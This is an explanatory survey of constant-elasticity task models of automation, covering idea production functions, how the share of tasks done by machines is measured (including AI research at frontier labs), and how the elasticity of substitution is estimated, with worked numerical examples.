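# Constant-elasticity task models of automation and their predictions for research output and GDP

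## Production functions, tasks and research: the basic terms

Economists have used task models to describe automation since the 1960s. These models treat making anything, whether a car, a vaccine or a country's whole output, as a set of tasks that people or machines can each carry out. A formula combines the finished tasks into a total. Much recent work uses a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a single number sets how far an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The models have drawn new interest because artificial intelligence may take over tasks both in ordinary production and in research, which produces better technology.

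We can say very little about how much faster a laboratory or an economy will go just from knowing that AI performs half its tasks. The speedup depends on how good the AI is at those tasks and how much the other half slows the whole. In a laboratory, discoveries may also get harder to make as they accumulate.

### From inputs to output

A production function is a rule that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. For a country, output ($Y$) is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services it produces in a year. The inputs are capital ($K$), meaning machines, buildings and computers, and labour ($L$), the work people do. The textbook version, known as Cobb-Douglas, multiplies them:

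$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of capital and labour. Economists don't observe TFP directly, so they infer its growth from the growth of output, capital and labour. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, capital 3 percent and hours worked 1 percent, and $\alpha$ is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 point of output growth and labour for about 0.7, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and of anything else that lets the same people and machines produce more.

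Economists introduced tasks partly to explain where such a function comes from. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first task-based model to David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, developed a theory of growth in which inventions let machines replace workers, but firms adopt them only where productivity is high. In the simplest version, the tasks multiply together and $\alpha$ is the fraction of tasks done by machines. If $A$ grows at 1 percent a year, long-run growth in output per worker is $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent, which is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 2 percent when they do half. Automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) addressed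 this by letting the economy invent new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017; final version 2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead made the tasks hard to substitute for one another. They treated AI as the latest stage of a 200-year process of automation and applied the same model to research.

### The CES formula

Take two equally important tasks, done in quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$. The CES function combines them like this:

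$$Y=\left[\tfrac12\,x_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12\,x_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one task rises by 1 percent relative to the other, a cost-minimising producer cuts its relative use of that task by $\sigma$ percent. The tasks are complements if $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

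Many papers replace the exponent with a single letter. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes it as $\theta$, while Aghion and colleagues write it as $\rho$, but the conversion is the same:

$$\theta=\rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

So $\theta=-1$ means $\sigma=0.5$, and $\sigma=0.3$ means $\theta\approx-2.33$. Aghion and colleagues also use $\theta$, but for the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each period. All values below are in $\sigma$.

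The formula is really a family of averages. Set both tasks to 1 and output is 1, whatever $\sigma$ is. Then raise the first task and leave the second alone:

| $\sigma$ | Exponent ($\theta$ or $\rho$) | Type of average | Output when $x_1=100$ | Output when $x_1$ is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-\infty$ | minimum | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
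| 0.9 | −0.11 | | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | geometric mean | 10 | no limit |
| $\infty$ | 1 | arithmetic mean | 50.5 | no limit |

At $\sigma=0$ the two tasks are like engines and chassis, where a hundred engines and one chassis make only one car. At $\sigma=\infty$ they are interchangeable, and a hundredfold gain in one raises total output about fiftyfold. At $\sigma=0.5$ the same gain multiplies output by only $2/(1/100+1)$, or 1.98, because the second task becomes a bottleneck. Most of that increase comes early, since a tenfold gain already multiplies output by 1.82.

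Any value of $\sigma$ below 1 implies a ceiling on output, which in this two-task example is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. At $\sigma = 0.9$ the ceiling is 512, which is hardly a constraint. Showing that tasks are complements therefore doesn't show that bottlenecks will matter much in practice, because that depends on how far $\sigma$ is below 1.

The table also understates the gain, because it holds the second task fixed. If the first task becomes a hundred times cheaper, a sensible manager moves people and money to the second. The laboratory in Benjamin Jones's model does this with a fixed budget. With $\sigma=0.5$ and spending split evenly at the start, a hundredfold improvement in half the tasks raises output 3.3-fold in his formula, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.

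### Many tasks, and two kinds of substitution

Real production has far more than two tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, line them up along an interval from 0 to 1 and replace the two-term sum with an integral, which is a sum over a very large number of very small tasks:

$$Y=Z\left(\int_0^1 a_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad Y_i=\psi_{Ki}K_i+\psi_{Li}L_i$$

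The weight $a_i$ reflects the importance of task $i$, and $Z$ captures productivity that isn't specific to any one task. The second equation shows how the economy performs task $i$. A unit of capital produces $\psi_{Ki}$ of it, a unit of labour produces $\psi_{Li}$, and the two amounts are added together. Machines and people are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, as when a combine harvester replaces people threshing by hand, and firms use whichever does the task more cheaply. Different tasks are complements if $\sigma$ is below 1, so extra threshing can't make up for seed that nobody planted.

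This is why the same technology can raise the demand for human work at one stage and lower it at another. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) analyses this change using one CES function nested inside another. While some steps of a complex task still need people, automating the others makes human work scarcer and more valuable. Once machines can do every step, people and machines become substitutes.

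The literature uses two different elasticities. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work mostly with the elasticity between total capital and total labour, and ask what happens if AI pushes it above 1. The $\sigma$ in a task model is the elasticity between tasks, which can stay at 0.5 even if the other rises above 1. If machines could do every task, capital would be a substitute for labour in the economy as a whole, even though threshing would still be a poor substitute for planting. Jones and Tonetti note that under partial automation, too, $\sigma$ no longer gives the elasticity between capital and labour once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

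Besides direct estimates, there is a historical argument for assuming that $\sigma$ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues point out that if research tasks were substitutes, accumulating capital would be enough to make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without automation. Instead, US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021).

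Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive as a result. This is good evidence against easy substitution, but it's weaker evidence for $\sigma<1$ than it seems, because a small weight on computing could also keep the gain small at $\sigma=1$. If that weight were 5 percent among all tasks, a 100-million-fold increase in computing would multiply output by only about 2.5.

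Papers in this literature disagree about whether tasks are complements, partly because they differ on what counts as a task. Nakamura and Zeira need $\sigma$ above 1 because they assume that producers adopt every new task. If tasks were complements, producers might well refuse a new one, since it could hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

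### Producing ideas

Research needs a production function of its own, because its output is an improvement in technology. Economists call it the idea production function. Charles Jones writes it as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology $A$ (the dot means change per unit of time). $R$ is research input, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda=1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda=0.5$, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because several teams are chasing the same result.

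The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. The evidence points to a positive $\beta$. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density on computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones converts this into a $\beta$ of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, where research effort has risen greatly while TFP growth has been flat or falling, he gets about 3, assuming $\lambda=1$.

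With $\beta=0.2$, each doubling of chip density cuts the growth rate that a given research effort can deliver by about 13 percent. After 21 doublings, or 42 years of Moore's law at one doubling every two years, maintaining the pace takes about 18 times the original effort, which matches the chip industry's experience. With $\beta=3$, by contrast, a single doubling of TFP cuts the growth rate from a given effort by a factor of eight.

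Other papers write the same function as $\dot A=R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$, where $\phi=1-\beta$. This form makes it easier to see that when $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, as it does for chips, past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

Automation enters through $R$. Both Aghion and colleagues and Benjamin Jones set $\lambda=1$ and replace the headcount with a CES combination of research tasks:

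$$R=\left(\int_0^1 r_j^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,dj\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The tasks $r_j$ might be choosing a question, designing a study, collecting data, running the analysis and writing up the results. Benjamin Jones deliberately leaves the research outcome unspecified. It could be a firm's productivity, survival with a particular heart condition or TFP for an entire economy, and the task shares and $\sigma$ can differ in each case.

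### Levels and growth rates

The same CES formula can give the quantity of goods a factory produces or the speed at which a laboratory improves technology. Doubling the factory's total doubles output once, while doubling the laboratory's total makes technology grow twice as fast, at least at first.

Economists call a one-off gain in output a level effect and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year. A 10 percent level gain makes it permanently 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, but growth then continues at 2 percent. If growth instead rises from 2 to 3 percent, the economy is 10 percent richer after about ten years and 63 percent richer after fifty. Over a short period the two effects can be impossible to tell apart. If a 10 percent level gain takes a decade to arrive, growth runs at roughly 3 percent for that decade,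 and an economist looking at the figures in year five cannot tell that it will return to 2 percent.

Faster research produces a mixture of the two when ideas get harder to find. With $\beta=3$ and $\lambda=1$, keeping TFP growth at 1 percent a year requires research input to grow at 3 percent. If AI doubles research input once, and input then goes back to growing at 3 percent, TFP growth jumps to 2 percent and then declines as ideas get harder to find. It falls to 1.5 percent after about 14 years and 1.25 percent after about 30, and eventually returns to 1 percent. The gain in the level of TFP is permanent, and TFP ends up 26 percent higher (a factor of $2^{1/3}$) than it would have been.

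For chips, with $\beta=0.2$, the same doubling of research input eventually raises density by a factor of 32 ($2^{5}$). This is far larger than a 26 percent gain in TFP, but the difference is partly one of units, since density ordinarily doubles every two years and TFP takes most of a lifetime to double. The factor of 32 equals ten years of ordinary progress in chips, while the 26 percent gain equals about 23 years of TFP growth at 1 percent a year.

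A one-time boost to research permanently raises the growth rate only if $\beta=0$ (that is, $\phi=1$). Aghion and colleagues find that the same condition applies to a one-time round of automation in research, provided that tasks are complements and capital keeps accumulating. Automation that continues year after year is different because it keeps adding to research input.

Percentage growth is the natural measure for GDP, but it may be the wrong one for a laboratory that produces protein structures or new materials. Suppose $\beta=1$, so that past results neither help nor hinder the next one, and a field with 1,000 known results is adding 100 a year. If AI doubles the field's research input, the field adds 200 a year from then on. Its growth rate rises from 10 percent to 20 percent, then falls back to 10 percent after five years, when it has 2,000 results, even though it still produces twice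 as many results a year as it did before AI.

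## The share of tasks that machines perform

The automated share, $a$, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti write it as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The automated share is hard to measure, and it can differ greatly from the share of spending, working hours or computer code that machines account for.

### Output at a given automated share

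Let $M$ be the total capacity of the machines and $L$ the total capacity of the people, in the same units of work. If $M=10$ and $L=1$, the machines can do ten times as much work as the people, but only on the tasks that machines are able to do. The tasks are equally important complements, so the best plan is to spread the machines evenly over their tasks and the people evenly over the rest. Each automated task then receives $M/a$ and each human task receives $L/(1-a)$. Putting these amounts into the CES formula gives

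$$Y=\left[a\left(\frac{M}{a}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\left(\frac{L}{1-a}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

and collecting the powers of $a$ and $1-a$ turns this into

$$Y=\left[a^{\frac1\sigma}M^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)^{\frac1\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same expression to model an AI laboratory. Here $M$ is effective compute, which is the physical computing capacity that runs AI researchers multiplied by the efficiency of their software.

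With $\sigma=0.5$ the formula is simple enough to work out by hand:

$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{a^2}{M}+\dfrac{(1-a)^2}{L}}$$

For $M=10$ and $L=1$ it gives these values:

| Automated share ($a$) | Machine capacity per automated task | Human capacity per human task | Output | Output with unlimited machine capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 4 |
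| 0.8 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.62 | 25 |
| 0.909 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 121 |

The middle columns show two effects of raising the automated share. People concentrate on fewer tasks, so going from $a=0.5$ to $a=0.8$ raises human capacity per task from 2 to 5. The same machines cover more tasks, so their capacity per task falls from 20 to 12.5. Output rises because the human tasks were the bottleneck, and the extra capacity on them adds more to output than the reduced capacity on automated tasks takes away.

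Jones and Tonetti call the second effect capital depletion. When they fit an ordinary CES function of total capital and total labour to the US private business sector, the productivity term attached to capital falls by 1 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Capital depletion offers an explanation for this fall even though machines did not get worse, because they had to cover many more tasks.

The last column of the table is the ceiling. When $\sigma$ is below 1 the exponent on $M$ is negative, so as $M$ grows without limit the machine term shrinks to zero. Only the human term is left:

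$$Y_{\max}=\left[(1-a)^{\frac1\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}=L\,(1-a)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ the ceiling is $1/(1-a)^2$, which is 4 when machines do half the tasks and 25 when they do 80 percent. At 80 percent, the ceiling rises from 5 at $\sigma=0$ to about 10 at $\sigma=0.3$ and nearly 10 million at $\sigma=0.9$.

The gain in output from better machines therefore depends on the share of tasks they do. If machines do half the tasks, raising their capacity from 10 to 100 increases output from 3.64 to 3.96, or 9 percent. If they do 80 percent of tasks, the same improvement more than doubles output, from 9.62 to 21.6. Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration in AI research rest on this need for machines both to do more tasks and to do them better.

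The two effects of a higher share cancel out when automated and human tasks are equally well supplied, that is when $M/a=L/(1-a)$. Solving for the share gives

$$a^*=\frac{M}{L+M}$$

which is 10/11, or about 0.909, in the example. Suppose machines become able to do 95 percent of the tasks. If people did only the remaining 5 percent, each of those tasks would get 20 units of human work while each automated task got about 10.5, and output would fall to 10.8. A sensible manager sends some people back. Tadepalli's solution puts $aL-(1-a)M$ of the human capacity on tasks that machines can also do, which here is 0.45, or 45 percent of everyone's time. Every task then gets 11 units and output stays at 11, the plain sum of human and machine capacity.

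People may keep doing work that machines can do because there aren't enough machines. With $M=1$, this happens once machines can do half the tasks, and output never exceeds 2, however many more tasks machines can do. With $M=100$, it happens only once machines can do 99 percent of the tasks.

### When a firm switches to machines

So far $a$ has been a fact about technology. In Jones and Tonetti's model it is a choice that firms make task by task. A firm uses a machine for task $i$ when

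$$\frac{r}{\psi_{Ki}}\le\frac{w}{\psi_{Li}}$$

where $r$ is the cost of renting a unit of capital, $w$ is the wage, and the $\psi$ terms are the amounts of the task that a unit of capital and a unit of labour can do. Each side is a cost per unit of task output. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes 10 forms in that time, at $3 a form. A machine that costs $6 an hour and manages only two forms also comes to $3. It is five times slower than the clerk, and yet any further improvement makes it the cheaper option. A raise for the clerk has the same effect with no change in the machine at all.

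The firm gains nothing at the moment of the switch. A thousand forms cost $3,000 both the day before and the day after, so the same spending produces the same output and productivity is unchanged. Jones and Tonetti prove more generally that the contribution of newly automated tasks to TFP growth is proportional to the cost of doing them with labour minus the cost of doing them with capital, so it is zero if firms switch exactly when the two costs are equal.

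The firm gains after the switch, as the machine improves. If the machine later processes three forms an hour, the cost of a form falls to $2. If the clerk were still processing the forms, a better machine would be worth nothing to the firm until it switched. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, and with wages and rental costs unchanged, a task that switched at equal cost is about half as expensive after twenty years as it would be if a person still did it.

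How much growth comes from automation depends on how long a task counts as newly automated. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute very little if Google counts as new only in its first year, but nearly everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new. A study that compares a factory that bought robots with one that didn't will usually count some of the later improvement as an effect of automation.

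The zero-gain result also depends on tasks switching smoothly from people to machines. In the worked example, when machines do half the tasks, an extra unit of human capacity adds 100 times as much to output as an extra unit of machine capacity. Machines are already far cheaper per unit of work at that point, so the firm would hand over more tasks at once if machines could do them. Raising the machine share from 50 to 51 percent immediately lifts output by 3.3 percent. Near 91 percent, where human and machine costs per unit of work are equal, another percentage point adds about 0.1 percent. The result therefore fits a gradual process such as the mechanisation of farming better than it fits a new AI model that can suddenly do a task for a hundredth of the wage. Such a model raises output immediately, and later improvements add to that gain.

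### Shares of cost, hours, jobs and code

In the worked example, machines do 80 percent of the tasks and $\sigma=0.5$. If every input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the machines receive 62 percent of total income when their capacity is 10, but only 1.6 percent when it is 1,000. People still do a fifth of the tasks at the higher capacity, and they receive over 98 percent of the income. The machines' share falls because they have become so abundant that their work is nearly free, even though they do 99.9 percent of all the work by volume.

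Employment doesn't change in this example either, because the model assumes that everyone stays employed and moves to other tasks. Real workers may not move so easily, but a high automated share doesn't by itself imply that jobs have disappeared.

The US figures show the same gap between the share of tasks automated and capital's share of income, though a milder one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income was 35, 33 and 42 percent in those years. Between 1950 and 2000, the automated share more than doubled while capital's share fell slightly, because capital's share rises as machines take on more tasks but falls as they get better at them.

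The tasks in a job may differ greatly in how long they take and how reliably a machine can do them. Anthropic's *Economic Research* uses data on how people use Claude, the company's AI model, to compare two measures of each occupation's exposure. The first is task coverage, and the second also accounts for how often Claude succeeds, how often workers do each task and how long it takes. Data entry keyers and radiologists are more exposed on the second measure than task coverage alone would suggest, while teachers and software developers are less exposed.

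The share of code that AI writes is perhaps the most widely quoted figure of this kind, and it is the furthest from $a$. At Anthropic it is 80 percent according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), and over 90 percent according to The Decoder. Yet in September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Writing code is only part of research, and people write more code when it takes less effort. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long, so counting it by volume, or by the hours a person would have needed, gives it far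 more weight than it had in the laboratory's plans before AI.

### Measuring the automated share

The ceiling formula depends on $1-a$, the part of the work that machines can't do, so errors in measuring $a$ matter more as it approaches 1. At $\sigma=0.5$, measuring $a$ as 50 percent when it is actually 52 percent lowers the calculated ceiling from 4.3 to 4, while measuring it as 95 percent when it is actually 97 percent lowers the ceiling from 1,111 to 400. Researchers have tried at least three ways of measuring $a$.

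Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarises sources, to estimate how automated each industry's tasks have been over time. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks. For car making, the suggested examples included engine assembly, windshield installation and managing the factory. Each task had to exist at the start of the period and be something people could in principle do. The system then scored how automated each task was at ten-year intervals, and the economists took a simple average across tasks. In recent years, that average is about 50 percent for retail and more than 85 percent for computers and electronics.

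Equal weights are right for $a$ in Jones and Tonetti's model because the importance of a task can be folded into the productivity of the machines and people who do it. The harder problem is that $a$ depends on how the system divides work into tasks. If it had split "managing the factory" into twenty separate tasks, the automated share in car making would have come out lower, with no change in any factory. The estimates also have no error bars yet, though Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get them. The March 2026 version is clearly a draft, and its printed instructions for the car industry mistakenly ask the system to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

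In the main estimates, people in private business lost about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks to machines each year. If the true rate was half that, the paper's robustness check shows that the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and for the software industry it turns negative. The claim that machines improve much faster than people therefore depends heavily on the language model's history being about right.

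**Inferring the share from the length of tasks.** Tadepalli works from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. Turning this into an automated share takes four assumptions:

- The time a human expert needs is a good measure of a task's difficulty.
- An AI can do every task shorter than its horizon $h$ and none that is longer.
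- Tasks count in proportion to the hours they would take a person.
- Above some length $h_0$, the share of hours in tasks longer than $T$ falls as a power of $T$ (a Pareto tail).

The human-only share is then

$$1-a=\bar F_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

where $\bar F_0$ is the share of hours in tasks longer than $h_0$, and $k$ describes how quickly long tasks thin out. Tadepalli estimates $k=1.31$ from METR's own test tasks, using a threshold of four hours. Each doubling of the horizon then automates $1-2^{-1.31}$, or about 60 percent, of whatever work is left.

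In METR's tasks, 74 percent of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours, so an AI with a four-hour horizon would have an automated share of 26 percent. Under the formula, the share rises to 70 percent at eight hours and 88 percent at sixteen. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR can measure. AI models' horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would shrink the human-only share by about 92 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's figure for this annual decline across all private business is 1.7 percent.

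These numbers describe METR's tests and are not a reliable measure of the automated share of work in a real laboratory. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. They average 3.2 on its 16-point "messiness" scale, and none is above 8. The estimate of $k$ also rests on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Lowering the threshold to one hour reduces $k$ to 0.52, while data on programmers' real work gives 1.87. Across this range, doubling the horizon would automate between 30 and 73 percent of the remaining work.

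The sharp cut-off at $h$ is also a problem. Anthropic finds in its usage data that Claude's success rate falls as the human time for a task rises, which supports the idea that longer tasks are harder, but the decline is gradual. Tadepalli justifies the cut-off with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task. In that model, an AI that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about five hours. Using five hours instead of 16 in the formula cuts the automated share from 88 percent to 47 percent. METR finds the same doubling time at either success rate, so the method is more reliable for the speed of automation, which is all Tadepalli needs, than for its level.

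Some short tasks may also stay with people for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Deciding what to try next may take only an hour, so under the formula machines would have taken over that task long ago.

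**Rating the work of a real laboratory.** Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright use the most direct method in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). According to Tadepalli, they sort the company's work on developing its models into 378 categories and score the degree of automation in each one. Categories that take up more of the staff's time count for more in the total. The 26 percent figure for work that Claude leads was published with these measurements. They cover actual research, including the parts that no benchmark covers, so they are the closest of the three to the $a$ of a research model.

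Anthropic's measure still differs from the automated share in the model. The model counts a task as automated when machines do it and people don't, and "leads" suggests a looser standard, which would make Anthropic's figure too high. The weights could make it too low. Suppose staff spend ten hours a week on each of ten categories of work, and Claude then takes over five of them completely while the staff move to the other five. The automated share is 50 percent when weighted by the original hours, but zero when weighted by current hours, because nobody spends time on the automated categories any more. If Anthropic uses current hours, its measure could stay low through a great deal of automation. Tadepalli's method avoids this by counting the hours a person *would* need to do the work.

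Outsiders can't check which of these biases is larger because Anthropic published only totals, not the list of categories or their ratings. It plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor figures like these. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University had complained in January 2026, in *When AI Builds AI*, that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The companies also choose different measures. OpenAI's November 2026 update tracks the use of agents relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, and lines of code changed, none of which converts directly into $a$.

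### New tasks and partly automated tasks

All of this assumes a fixed list of tasks, each of which is either automated or not. In practice, the list changes and tasks can be partly automated. Repairing computers, for example, was not a task in 1900, and Jones and Tonetti's fixed list can include it only as part of a new procedure for an old task. They also tried extending the model so that the economy can invent new kinds of goods that need new tasks. This made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

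The choice affects measurement, though, because a list of tasks that all existed in 1950 includes only those that people have had the longest time to automate. Suppose machines do 81 of 100 old tasks, and the economy has since added 50 new ones, of which machines do 10. The automated share is 81 percent on the old list and 61 percent on the full one. Treating the new work as a procedure within old tasks doesn't remove the difficulty. If a computer keeps a firm's accounts and a technician keeps the computer running, bookkeeping is only partly automated.

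Jones and Tonetti give a partly automated task a percentage score and average it with the scores of other tasks. But a score of 50 percent for every task in an industry could mean that machines do half the steps of each task, or that half the firms have automated each task completely. Output can be much lower in the first case, because the steps that still need people limit how much the whole task can produce, as in Growiec's analysis.

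As in the earlier worked example, output has a ceiling of 4 when $\sigma=0.5$ between tasks, machine capacity is unlimited, and machines do half the tasks from start to finish. If machines instead do half the *steps* of every task, and the steps within a task can't substitute for one another at all, the ceiling is 2. People concentrate on their half of the steps and do twice as much of each, which doubles the output of every task. If people keep only a tenth of the steps, such as checking code that an AI has written, the ceiling is 10. It would be 100 if machines did nine tenths of the tasks completely, even though the average score would be 90 percent in both cases.

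## The elasticity of substitution between tasks and how it is estimated

Most of the worked examples so far use $\sigma=0.5$. Nobody has directly estimated $\sigma$ for a whole economy, because statistical offices record wages, hours and machines but not the price and quantity of every task. Modellers therefore take a value from estimates of other quantities.

### Three elasticities

The letter $\sigma$ denotes three different elasticities. The first is the task elasticity from the earlier sections. The second is the capital-labour elasticity, which measures how much more capital firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The third, estimated in studies of AI companies, is the compute-researcher elasticity, which measures how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for running experiments.

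Economists have measured the capital-labour elasticity far more often than the other two. Jones and Tonetti use it as an upper bound on the task elasticity. When wages rise, firms economise on the tasks that people do, and they also hand some of those tasks to machines. The task elasticity reflects only the economising, while the capital-labour elasticity includes the handover as well. If tasks are alike in how much capital or labour they need, the ratio of capital to labour is

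$$\frac{K}{L}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ the rental cost of capital and $a$ the automated share. Suppose $\sigma=0.3$, machines do 50 of 100 tasks, and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If no task changes hands, capital per worker rises by 2.9 percent. If the higher wage also leads firms to automate one more task, the ratio $a/(1-a)$ goes from 50/50 to 51/49, and capital per worker rises by 7.1 percent in total. An economist who saw only the totals would report an elasticity of about 0.72, more than twice the true $\sigma$.

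The bound doesn't determine how far below it $\sigma$ lies, since that depends on how many tasks are close to switching. With AI it may also depend on the size of the firm. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies automation with a fixed cost for each task, such as training or fine-tuning a model. If fine-tuning a vision system costs $100,000 and saves 20 cents an inspection, it pays for a factory that makes a million inspections but not for one that makes ten thousand. The elasticity between labour and AI is therefore derived within the paper's economic model rather than taken as a given constant.

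### Estimates from production

The usual way to estimate the capital-labour elasticity is to see how capital per worker moves with relative prices. If firms minimise costs,

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma_{KL}\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma_{KL})\ln\frac{A_L}{A_K}$$

where $A_L$ and $A_K$ are the productivities of labour and capital. The last term causes the trouble, because nobody observes it. Suppose wages double relative to the cost of capital over thirty years, and capital per worker doubles too. The obvious reading is an elasticity of 1. But if labour's productivity also doubled relative to capital's, the equation holds for every value of $\sigma_{KL}$. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time can't settle the matter without further assumptions.

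One solution is to use wage differences that have nothing to do with technology. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares US manufacturing plants in places with different local wages. Advanced factories might raise local wages, so the paper isolates wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which attracts workers whatever machines the factories use. It estimates an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the individual plant.

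For US manufacturing as a whole they got 0.5 to 0.7. The figure is higher because a wage rise also makes the goods of labour-intensive plants more expensive, so customers move to plants that use more machinery. In their simplest model the overall elasticity is a weighted average:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=(1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}}+\chi\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how readily customers switch between plants' products, and $\chi$ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the plant's elasticity, 4 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.05 for $\chi$, the total elasticity is 0.58. About a third of it comes from customers switching, which is also the proportion Oberfield and Raval found. The plant's elasticity is the better guide to $\sigma$ if the model's tasks are those inside one factory. If they are the tasks of a whole economy, the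 total is more appropriate, because buying a machine-made chair instead of a hand-made one also substitutes some tasks for others.

Jones and Tonetti report that Young (2025) fitted a CES function of capital, labour and intermediate goods to US industry data and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.4 to 0.5.

These numbers are well below the average published estimate. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates, averaging 0.9, from 121 studies. Publication bias seems to account for much of that average. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so a precise study with a standard error of 0.1 can report a significant elasticity of 0.2, while a noisy one with a standard error of 0.4 needs at least 0.8. If researchers and journals prefer significant results,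 the noisy studies that get published will be the ones with large estimates. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it lowered the average to 0.5.

Their preferred estimate is lower still, at 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends to 0.6. They get from 0.5 to 0.3 by judging that comparisons between industries are better than comparisons between countries, and that a study should use data on the return to capital as well as on wages. Both judgements are defensible, but someone who rejected them would get an estimate closer to 0.5.

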